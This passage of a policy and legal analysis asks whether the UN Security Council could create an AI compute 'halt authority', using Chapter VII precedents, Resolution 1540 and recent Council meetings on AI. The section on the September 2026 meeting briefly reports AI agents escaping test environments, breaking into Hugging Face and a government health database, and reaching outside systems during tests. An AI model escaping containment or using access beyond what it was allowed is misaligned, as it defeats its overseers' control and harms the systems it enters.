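
| | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 9: Britain, France, the United States and six elected members | 4 elected members | 2: China and Russia | Passes |
| Second vote | 14: everyone else | 1: the United States | None | Fails |

The first resolution would bind China, Russia and the four opponents as firmly as the nine supporters. The second would fail and bind nobody, despite having five more votes. In June 2025, for example, 14 members voted for a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, but the United States vetoed it.

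A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, so seven abstentions can also defeat it without a veto. This gives the elected members some bargaining power even when all five permanent members agree. A government can vote on a Chapter VII resolution even when its own industry is at stake, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, which do not fall under Chapter VII.

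### The Yugoslavia tribunal and the *Tadić* ruling

In May 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the Council used Chapter VII to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. The UN Secretary-General had considered a treaty but advised against it because negotiation and ratification would take too long and the states that mattered most might never ratify. Supporters of a halt authority could make nearly the same argument.

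The court's first defendant, a Bosnian Serb named Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create it. The trial judges replied that they could not review the Council's decisions. In October 1995 the appeals judges disagreed with them and examined the question themselves, reasoning that any court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction. They then upheld the tribunal in three steps:

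1. The Council has wide discretion in finding a threat to the peace, but it must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. An armed conflict was plainly under way, so this finding raised no difficulty.
2. Article 41 does not mention courts, but its list is only illustrative. A measure qualifies if it does not involve armed force.
3. The Council is not a court, but it can still create one as a means of restoring peace.

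The second and third steps would help a halt authority a good deal. An order to stop computing looks more like the interruption of economic relations and communications than a criminal trial does. The Council also has no engineers, but on the judges' reasoning it could still set up a body that employed them. The first step is less useful because the case concerned a war, so the judges did not have to decide how broadly "threat" can be interpreted.

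The tribunal could require every state to arrest its suspects and hand them over. For most states this was almost no burden. Germany, where Tadić was living, passed a law and handed over one prisoner. The burden was heavy for Serbia, which complied slowly. The tribunal indicted the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić in July 1995, and Serbia arrested him in May 2011. A halt order would heavily burden every country with data centres from the first day, so Serbia is a better guide than Germany to how they would behave.

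### The inspectors in Iraq

Resolution 687 created a body much closer to a halt authority. The Council adopted it by 12 votes to 1, with two abstentions, in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new Special Commission would inspect the sites and supervise the destruction, and the IAEA would do the same for nuclear material. The inspectors could visit places that Iraq had never declared, take documents and fly over the country.

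The IAEA's first team reached Iraq about six weeks after the vote, and over the next seven years the inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Iraq constantly obstructed them and hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and none returned for four years.

A halt authority would have very little of the force behind Resolution 687. Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept the terms to get a formal ceasefire. An almost total trade embargo stayed in place while it complied, and foreign air forces patrolled much of its airspace. A worldwide halt would apply to the countries that supplied those air forces, and no outside power could make them obey.

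The inspections also gave states a reason to distrust inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's government. Any state that runs military and civilian AI in the same data centres will remember this when inspectors ask for access.

The resolution also set a more encouraging precedent. It led to a Compensation Commission, which took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and paid about 52 billion dollars to victims of the invasion. The 15 states on the Security Council also governed the commission, but without vetoes, and nine votes were normally enough for a decision. So the permanent members have once agreed to give a coercive power to a body in which none of them could block a decision alone. They must have found this easier to accept because the money was Iraq's.

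### Whether AI development can threaten the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the term for much more than invasions. In 1977 it found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat and imposed an arms embargo. In 1992 it found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism was a threat. In Resolutions 1373, on terrorism, and 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, the Council treated worldwide problems as threats and imposed duties on every state, which critics attacked as legislation. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security, but it did not invoke Chapter VII and imposed no obligations.

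A finding that AI threatens the peace would be a further step, but a plausible one. The South African case shows that the Council can act against the build-up of a dangerous capability before anyone uses it, and a threat is by definition a harm that has not happened yet. In 1977, however, the Council had a government to blame, whereas the danger from AI comes from many companies, most of which break no law, and from systems that do not yet exist.

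A second difficulty is that a government could accept a Council finding that the race to superintelligent AI threatens the peace and still object that the remedy goes far beyond that threat. Most of the chips in the example order serve customers, including banks and hospitals. The Council has imposed sweeping measures before, such as the embargo on Iraq, which stopped nearly all trade to put pressure on one regime. That embargo caused so much hardship among civilians that the Council later turned to narrower sanctions.

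Founding the authority this way would be harder politically than legally. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security matter without imposing obligations on anyone. It won 12 votes, but Russia vetoed it.

The Council has done little to prepare a finding on AI. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped" and concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus needed for a new subsidiary body on AI. It recommends starting with regular briefings and a clearer account of when AI could amount to a threat. A halt authority would also be a new subsidiary body, with far more power than the one the centre thinks the members are not ready to create.

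#### Who could review the finding

No court has a general power to strike down a Council resolution. The ICJ said in 1971 that it has no power of judicial review over UN bodies, although it can comment on the legality of their decisions when the question arises in a case. The judges in *Tadić* could examine the Council's action only because a defendant had challenged their jurisdiction. A halt authority would have no judges of its own unless its founders appointed some.

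Courts can still block the laws that implement a resolution. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a Security Council committee listed him as a supporter of terrorism. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation freezing his assets because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. The Security Council's resolution remained valid, but the EU could no longer apply it to him in the same way. A data centre operator in Ireland might use that ruling to fight a shutdown order, and even an unsuccessful case could take up several of the order's 12 months.

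### The Council's meetings on AI

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Albania and the United Arab Emirates later organised an informal session on AI and hate speech, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The United States called the second formal meeting in December 2024.

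China's ambassador, Fu Cong, set out his country's main complaint at the 2024 meeting when he said that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). He also opposed technology barriers based on ideology, presumably meaning American export controls on chips.

South Korea made a high-level meeting on AI the main event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025. China's vice foreign minister told the meeting that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Responding for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control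 and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

The Council returned to AI three times in the autumn of 2026. An informal dialogue on 2 September covered the use of AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. The meeting of 23 September was about losing control of AI. On 24 November, in a debate on technology and conflict, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, shared methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He told the Council that it had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising the peace. The Council did not impose a binding duty on any state or company at these meetings.

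### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting of ministers during the General Assembly's busiest week. It was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Recent incidents involving AI agents had prompted the meeting. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outside systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

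#### What the speakers asked for

Four outsiders briefed the Council. The first was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He told the members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to hurry, saying that the race results from their own choices and that they could slow down if they wanted to.

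Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc adds that Bengio also called for licensing of the most advanced AI. Licensing comes closest to a halt of all the speakers' requests, because a regulator can keep a system from running by refusing it a licence.

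Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring AI systems' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of new weaknesses. He also said that AI companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should help shape them.

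Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who spoke by video, first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then proposed ways for states to assess advanced AI systems and verify one another's commitments. Finally, he proposed common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

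Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the most sceptical of alarm. He warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions, and he thought the greater danger was an imbalance between those who have powerful AI and those who don't. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he favoured wider use of open-source tools. He said his company had defended itself with AI, and Reuters reports that it used a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. This is awkward for supporters of a halt, because a 90 per cent cut would also take computing power away from people defending against AI systems already at large.

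Licensing is the only one of these proposals that the Council could have used to stop a chip. Most of the proposals would also work without Chapter VII, through an ordinary agreement among willing states. Amodei has called a pause infeasible, so he was unlikely to request one. But his verification proposals and the incident reports that all the speakers wanted would supply the evidence required for an Article 39 finding.

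#### What the permanent members answered

**The United States** refused. Kratsios said concern about controlling AI was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". President Trump had been blunter the day before, when he told the General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) covered the speech, in which he also said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

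China's Fu Cong called for a global framework with broad agreement behind it, with the UN as the main channel for AI governance and a stronger voice for developing countries. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) says he also asked for better regulation and emergency response, and for cross-border cooperation against the risks of AI. But he insisted that each country has the right to choose its own AI technology and attacked exclusive blocs that force others to take sides. He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China initiated in Shanghai.

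**Russia's** deputy ambassador said that humans must control what AI does and that each state should decide on the controls for itself, as quoted by 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, another Chinese report. The deputy ambassador also said that international dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus. A consensus rule would let any one government block a halt, which is stricter than the Council's own rule.

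**Britain** sided with the speakers. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said AI companies were right to warn governments, in stark terms, that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. He wanted companies to be open about their systems and governments to be better prepared for accidents. He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards.

**France** went furthest. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, and he compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. France also argued that AI falls within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in cyber, biological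 and chemical weapons easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

France's argument could serve as the first draft of an Article 39 finding, but a finding based on weapons expertise would more naturally support controls on particular models than a cut in all computing. France also does not oppose the AI race itself. President Macron told the General Assembly that week that every region should develop its own computing power and language models.

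No permanent member proposed a body that could order a halt. China's position is more compatible with such a body than America's or Russia's, because China accepts that the UN should lead. But a framework with broad agreement is very different from an order that a majority of the Council can impose, and China would keep its veto in either case.

### The veto at the beginning and the end

A permanent member that leads in AI has strong reasons to block a halt authority. A 90 per cent cut in chips would take nine million from a country with ten million, and 90,000 from a country with 100,000. The leader would keep its ranking, but it would lose a year in which it expected to pull further ahead, while its rivals would have time to study what it had already published. It can avoid all of this by vetoing the resolution. The other members could ask the General Assembly, where there is no veto, to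 recommend a halt, but the Assembly cannot compel any country to comply.

The veto may matter just as much once a halt is under way. As with the MIRI draft, deadlock would prolong a halt that had no end date, because any permanent member could block the resolution to lift it. David Caron, an American lawyer, called this the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. Iraq was subject to it for 12 years under Resolution 687, which provided that the embargo on Iraqi exports would end only once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The United States and Britain would not agree, and the Council lifted the embargo only in May 2003, after the two countries had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government.

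Deadlock in the Council ends a measure that needs renewal but leaves one with no end date in force. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they continue although Russia and China would like to ease them. The panel of experts that monitored the sanctions needed renewal every year. In March 2024, 13 members voted to renew it but Russia vetoed the renewal, so the panel no longer exists to report on who breaks the sanctions.

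The drafters of a halt could choose among several endings:

| Clause in the resolution | What one permanent member could do alone |
|---|---|
| The halt continues until the Council lifts it | Keep it in force indefinitely |
| The halt expires after 12 months unless the Council renews it | End it after the twelfth month |
| The halt expires, but returns if a named state reports a danger and the Council does not vote to keep it lifted | Bring it back, if it is the named state or can count on that state to report |

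The last of these has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Resolution 2231 suspended the Council's sanctions but allowed any party to the deal to complain that Iran was breaking it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China deny that the restored sanctions are valid.

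An open-ended halt would be the hardest to pass, because any permanent member could veto a later resolution to end it. Russia has far less AI compute than the United States and could use its veto to keep American data centres switched off for years, a risk no American president would accept. A fixed term removes that risk, so the only version with much chance of passing is one that any permanent member can end after a year by vetoing its renewal.

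Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure could also set a different voting rule for ending it. A halt resolution might, for example, let any 11 members extend it for six months, with no vetoes. The Compensation Commission shows that the permanent members can accept such an arrangement. But they would have to accept this one before the vote, when each could still refuse, and it would cover a power over their own industries.

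### The example order before the Council

If governments held to the positions they took in September 2026, an American veto would defeat the order on the first day, even if the other 14 Council members voted for it.

If a grave accident instead changed minds in Washington and Beijing, and no other permanent member objected, the Council could move fast. It imposed a nearly complete trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. But shared alarm does not guarantee such speed. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the Council did not pass a resolution on it until 1 July, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the organisation.

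In the resolution, the Security Council would find that uncontrolled AI development threatens the peace. It would decide that, for 12 months, every state must limit the industrial AI compute on its territory to a tenth of what was running on the day of the vote. It would also create the halt authority to count chips and share out the remaining tenth.

The Council would have to order governments directly to make the cut instead of leaving it to the new body. The Yugoslavia tribunal issued its first indictment about 18 months after its founding, and a 12-month halt would be over by then. Even the six weeks the IAEA needed to reach Iraq would be an eighth of the term. If most chips already carried Buterin's modules, and the bodies that signed for them agreed to obey the Council, the chips could stop within a week of the vote.

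The order would bind all 193 UN members, so no country could lawfully keep its chips running by refusing to join. This is a large improvement on the treaty route, where outsiders with a tenth of the world's compute could defeat the halt. Taiwan remains a gap because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and is not a UN member. The UN treats Taiwan as part of China, but Beijing does not control its data centres.

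National law would again cause delay. In the United States, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 could shorten the delay, because it lets the president carry out Article 41 measures without a new vote in Congress. But Congress wrote the act mainly for sanctions, and it covers economic relations and communications with foreign countries, so a company that ran American chips for American customers could argue that the act does not apply to it. Congress can also overrule the Council within the United States. In 1971 it allowed imports of chrome from white-ruled Rhodesia, in breach of Council sanctions, and a federal appeals court held the next year that it could.

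India would have to switch off nine-tenths of its AI compute on the orders of a Council on which it had no seat in 2026. Japan and Germany had no seat either. All three consented to the Charter when they joined the UN, which would make the order legal. But India joined in 1945, and an Indian voter might reasonably ask why Britain should still have a veto over India's data centres. Such old and general consent would be weak support for the order's legitimacy if the halt became unpopular.

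A state that wanted its chips back would more likely stay in the UN and disobey the resolution than leave. Leaving would be drastic. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the only member that has ever announced its departure, Indonesia in 1965, came back the following year.

If a small state switched its chips back on early, the Council could impose sanctions, as it has on North Korea, though North Korea has gone on building nuclear weapons. If the United States or China did so in the sixth month, it could veto any resolution to punish it. The other members would then have to decide whether to keep their own chips off for six more months while their strongest competitor ran its chips at full power. The Council could release them early only by another resolution, which the same government could veto.

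## Resolution 1540 and the charge of global legislation

The Security Council has occasionally gone beyond responding to a crisis and told every government what laws to pass. It did so in 2001 on terrorism and again in 2004, when Resolution 1540 obliged all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. Critics called this global legislation, meaning rules that bind all states generally and without time limit, and argued that the UN Charter gives the Council no power to make such rules. A proposal for the Council to found an AI halt authority would face the same charge, so how states reacted to those two resolutions is good evidence of how they would react to a halt.

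### Two resolutions that bind everyone

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, refuse them refuge, and report within 90 days to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee. Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had only four. The Council's vote made the core of that treaty binding on all 189 UN members.

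*A Quest for Legitimacy* (Ahrnens, 2007) describes an older division of labour in which the General Assembly dealt with general problems and future conduct, while the Security Council acted on particular situations. Resolution 1373 broke with this division because it named no offending country and had no limit in time or place.

Resolution 1540 applied the same method to weapons. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, set out its three main duties:

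- States must give no support to non-state actors who try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
- States must prohibit these activities in their own law, along with any help or financing for them.
- States must control the weapons and related materials on their territory, which includes keeping accounts of them, guarding them, policing borders and controlling exports.

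Each government had six months to send a first report to a committee of all 15 Council members. The committee had a two-year mandate, but the duties on governments had no end date.

The sponsors were mainly worried about terrorists, but they defined a non-state actor as any person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes an ordinary company that transports chemical weapons without a permit. South Africa worried that controls on materials with both civilian and military uses would affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. The resolution is therefore a precedent for Council rules that affect private industry. But it left governments a good deal of freedom. Under *S/RES/1540 (2004)*, each state adopts "appropriate effective laws" through its own procedures, so a parliament could choose the penalties and a ministry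 could design the permits.

### Seven months of drafting

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. The United States and Britain began the drafting and then brought in the other three permanent members. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) traces the text through its successive versions. A first draft circulated among the five in October. Between the drafts of 16 and 19 December, the drafters added the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to two paragraphs, and by January those words covered every operative paragraph. Early versions also called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments where necessary, which could have meant stopping ships. China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the drafters removed "interdict".

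The negotiations were formally limited to the five permanent members until March 2004, but drafts circulated more widely. Datan thinks this was intentional, because the issues were so politically sensitive that they required as much outside input as a Council negotiation allowed. When the elected members joined the talks, several governments complained that the text did not mention disarmament. The sponsors added a reference to it, and Datan suspects they had left it out at first to have something to concede.

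Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland then asked for a public debate. This was unusual, since the Council normally discusses its drafts behind closed doors. There was little time for one. Germany held the presidency in April, and the Arms Control Association reported that American officials wanted a vote before Pakistan, the member with the most doubts, took over in May.

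### The open debate of 22 April 2004

More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at the debate, and each had four minutes. The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows wide agreement that terrorists must not get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but much less agreement that the Council should write the rules. The Philippine ambassador, who spoke first, said that his country made no such weapons but would have the same duties as countries that did, and that "those who are bound should be heard."

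Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation to states. He said that existing treaties already covered most of the problem and that negotiations among equal states could improve them. He accepted that the threat was real but not that it was imminent, so he denied it was a threat to the peace under Article 39. He also thought that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes should not oversee non-proliferation. Pakistan had its own reasons for caution. It had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a smuggling network led by its nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had recently become public.

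India's ambassador, Vijay Nambiar, accepted that a treaty might take years, but he objected to the Council's growing habit of assuming "new and wider powers of legislation". In this case the Council would both define the rules and supervise them, and he asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" He feared that this would upset the Charter's balance between the Council and the General Assembly. He also complained that Resolution 1373 had produced repetitive reports without matching practical results.

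Other governments argued directly from the Charter. Indonesia held that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily, and that the Charter does not allow the Council to enact "global legislation". Iran denied that the Council could act as a global legislature. Egypt argued that the Council's job is to monitor compliance with the Charter, not to add to it, according to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004). Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", and AI fits that description well.

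Few supporters claimed that the Council had a general power to legislate. Britain argued that only the Council could act with enough speed and authority. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal, but thought there was no time to negotiate one. Algeria conceded that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, yet supported the resolution as an exceptional measure. Spain's ambassador said openly that the Council was legislating for the whole international community, and should therefore preferably act by consensus and after consulting non-members.

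New Zealand pointed out that the resolution would also restrain countries that had deliberately stayed outside the main weapons treaties, which no amendment to those treaties could do. The point is relevant to any treaty that some countries refuse to join.

Six days later the Council adopted the resolution by 15 votes to none. The record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows that Pakistan voted for it, although Akram repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". The sponsors had revised the text three times, and he listed what Pakistan had gained: the duties would apply only to future events, no state would have to join a treaty against its will, and the committee would last no longer than two years. He added that Pakistan, though it was accepting a duty to pass laws, would accept no inspection of its nuclear sites.

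### Whether the Council may make general rules

The lawyer Matthew Happold set out the main legal objection in a 2003 article on Resolution 1373. He argued that Chapter VII lets the Council respond to specific situations but not lay down general rules. The Council could, for example, order a named government to hand over suspects because that government's conduct threatens the peace. But in Happold's view, terrorism in general is a kind of behaviour, not a situation, so the Council exceeded its powers when it told every state how to deal with all future cases. Björn Elberling also concluded in 2005, after Resolution 1540, that legislating exceeds the Council's powers.

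The Council's earlier practice gives this distinction some support. In *Tadić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges observed that the UN system has no legislature in the technical sense, but they could still uphold the tribunal because it was a response to one war. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that nearly all Chapter VII measures before 2001 concerned particular situations or conduct, and that even the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda fit this pattern.

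Defenders of the Council begin with the Charter's wording. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", and the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. In a 2005 article, Stefan Talmon read these provisions as allowing the Council to address general threats and impose general duties, and he thought that states' acceptance of the two resolutions supported this reading. But in his view such rules must serve peace and security and must not burden states more than the threat justifies.

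Paul Szasz, a former UN legal official, had already welcomed Resolution 1373 in 2002. He argued that treaty-making had fallen behind the world's urgent needs and that the Council's new tool could help if used prudently. Hou's *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator* goes further, arguing that nothing in the Charter prevents the Council from legislating. That argument is weak on its own, because a body with listed powers does not gain another just because it isn't forbidden.

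The textual arguments on the two sides are fairly evenly matched, but in practice the lack of court review favours the defenders. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat any Council resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice proves willing to judge it. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has become a legislature and calls the resolutions a misuse of power, but still considers them binding. A government that refused to comply on Happold's grounds would have a respectable argument but no obvious court in which to make it.

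### Treaties, vetoes and subsidiarity

Even if the Council may lawfully legislate, there are reasons to think it should not. José Alvarez, an American international lawyer, objected in 2003 that Council legislation bypasses multilateral treaties, which he regarded as the best way to serve the interests of the whole international community. A state negotiating a treaty can ask for changes and refuse to sign. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, 176 of the UN's 191 members had no vote.

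The standard reply is that there was a gap and no time to fill it another way. The weapons treaties dealt mainly with what states do, and talks on a separate treaty against nuclear terrorism had stalled. Asada (2007), in *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540*, compares legislation by the Council to a treaty that all UN members ratify instantly, with no exceptions. Later events weaken the reply somewhat, because the General Assembly adopted the stalled treaty in April 2005, only a year after the vote, and it entered into force in 2007. But that treaty did not cover chemical or biological weapons, and it bound only the states that joined.

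Critics also say that the permanent members bind others while exempting themselves. Resolution 1540 did not formally exempt them, and Britain's ambassador stressed after the vote that the duties applied equally to permanent members. In practice, though, each of the five could veto any penalty for its own failure to comply. The resolution also let them keep their nuclear arsenals, although it required them, like every other state, to guard and account for their weapons.

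A clearer example of exemption is Resolution 1422 of July 2002, which Wang discusses together with Resolutions 1373 and 1540. The United States, which had not joined the International Criminal Court, vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia while seeking protection for its peacekeepers. The Council then asked the court not to pursue peacekeepers from states outside the court for 12 months, and renewed the request in 2003. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq, the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and gave up. So a permanent member can extract an exemption by threatening to block something else, but it needs nine votes each time the exemption comes up for renewal.

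A further objection rests on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot do the job as well. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (Tsagourias, 2011) argues that legal means cannot stop the UN's powers from growing at its members' expense, because there are no enforceable criteria and no compulsory way to settle disputes. Tsagourias therefore proposes subsidiarity as a guide to who should legislate and how. He finds the principle in Article 2(7), which protects states' domestic affairs.

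Resolution 1540 meets this standard reasonably well. Smugglers can operate from whichever country has the weakest controls, which is a good reason to set a minimum that applies everywhere. But states know their own courts and industries better than the Council does. France's ambassador described a similar division of labour, in which the Council set the goals and each state decided on penalties, regulations and practical measures.

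A symposium paper, *Legislator of Last Resort*, reaches a similar compromise. It finds the Council's legitimacy more secure in enforcing law than in making it. But it considers non-proliferation suitable for general rules, because the field is narrow and closely tied to peace, and because general obligations respect the formal equality of states.

### Conditions for legitimate legislation

Asada welcomes Resolution 1540 but does not think a serious threat justifies every measure that would work against it. He argues that if the Council is going to legislate again, states need some shared understanding of the conditions for doing so. He argues this partly on principle and partly because rules stay effective for a long time only if states regard them as legitimate. He also expects states to carry out the rules better if they have accepted the terms on which the Council makes them.

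Governments that spoke in April 2004 proposed a number of such terms:

- **Urgency.** Switzerland would accept Council legislation only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need. South Korea took much the same view.
- **A real gap.** Algeria wanted the resolution to cover only what treaties had left out, without adding to or competing with the duties in them.
- **Wide support.** Peru said that a critical mass of countries had to back the text to give it legitimacy.
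- **A time limit.** Switzerland wanted a provisional regime that states would review in the light of experience. Egypt wanted the Council to step back once states had ratified an agreement.
- **Clear duties.** Several governments complained that they could not tell which materials they had to control.
- **Access to courts.** Sweden wanted anyone who claimed that the new measures violated their rights to be able to go to a national court.

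Resolution 1540 met the condition of wide support fairly well, at least by the time of the vote. The case for urgency was weaker, since the sponsors had spent months on the text before most members saw it. The resolution did worst on the time limit, because only the committee's mandate had an end date, although Switzerland had wanted the whole regime to be provisional.

### What states did afterwards

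First reports were due by 28 October 2004. The committee's periodic reviews show how slowly they came in.

| Review | States that had sent a first report | UN members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 129 | 191 | 68% |
| July 2008 | 155 | 192 | 81% |
| End of 2016 | 176 | 193 | 91% |
| End of 2022 | 185 | 193 | 96% |

Almost every state eventually reported, including many that had disputed the Council's right to ask for a report. Most of those that reported late were probably short of staff rather than making a legal protest. In a Council debate in February 2007, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru said that small states found reporting difficult, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Indonesia took part in the process even though it was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role. North Korea, one of the countries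 that most worried the sponsors, never reported.

A report is also much easier to produce than an effective system of controls. The committee keeps a checklist for each country. Wang cites its 2016 count of 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the 193 members. An entry might record that a country has a law against making chemical weapons, or that it licenses exports of certain equipment. Many entries were still blank in 2016, 12 years after the vote. A completed entry shows that a law exists, but not whether customs officers apply it. In 2008 the committee concluded that states needed to do far more, and the Council has since called full implementation a long-term task.

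The committee has lasted much longer than its original two years. The Council renewed its mandate for two years in 2006, for three in 2008 and for ten in 2011. After two short extensions, it renewed the mandate again in November 2022, until November 2032. Many supporters had called the resolution an exceptional measure or a stopgap, but no general treaty has replaced it.

The Council legislated again in 2014, when it required states to punish people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and in 2017, when it required them to collect airline passenger data. Wang finds that it has otherwise largely refrained from legislating over the past decade, and attributes this partly to the lessons of Resolution 1540 and partly to worse relations among the major powers.

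Agreement in the Security Council is much harder to reach when a permanent member's own technology is at stake, as a vote in April 2024 showed. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution that affirmed the existing treaty ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons for that purpose. American officials suspected that Russia was developing one. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, even though it would have added little to what Russia had already accepted by treaty.

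### The precedent applied to a halt

The two resolutions make it harder to argue that the Council can never impose general duties on every state. They are much weaker evidence that states would accept a halt. Resolution 1540 required governments to suppress something that nearly all of them already opposed, and Pakistan said it already met most of the requirements. Training and running AI models is legal almost everywhere, and many governments subsidise it. The example order would require those governments to stop most of an industry they had been encouraging, and the United States and China would have to stop the most.

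Alvarez's objection about bypassing treaties is considerably stronger for AI. By 2004, treaties had already banned chemical and biological weapons, and most states had renounced nuclear ones. The Council extended those commitments to private groups. No comparable treaty covers AI, so the gap is larger, but states have never agreed on what should fill it, and the Council would be making that basic choice for them.

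A halt also strengthens the sovereignty objection, because it leaves governments so little freedom. India could satisfy Resolution 1540 with its own export law, definitions and penalties, whereas the example order gives every country the same percentage and deadline. Checking compliance would also require outsiders to inspect data centres or monitor them remotely. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 won votes by promising that any enforcement would need a new Council decision, and Pakistan ruled out inspections altogether. If a country with a tenth of the world's chips made the same reservation about its data centres, nobody could be sure that the halt was working.

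Talmon's requirement of proportionality would also be hard to meet. A ban on giving nerve gas to terrorists barely affects honest businesses, but the example order would also stop chips that serve hospitals and banks. The founders could reduce this problem by reserving the remaining tenth for essential services, or by stopping training first and cutting other uses only if that failed.

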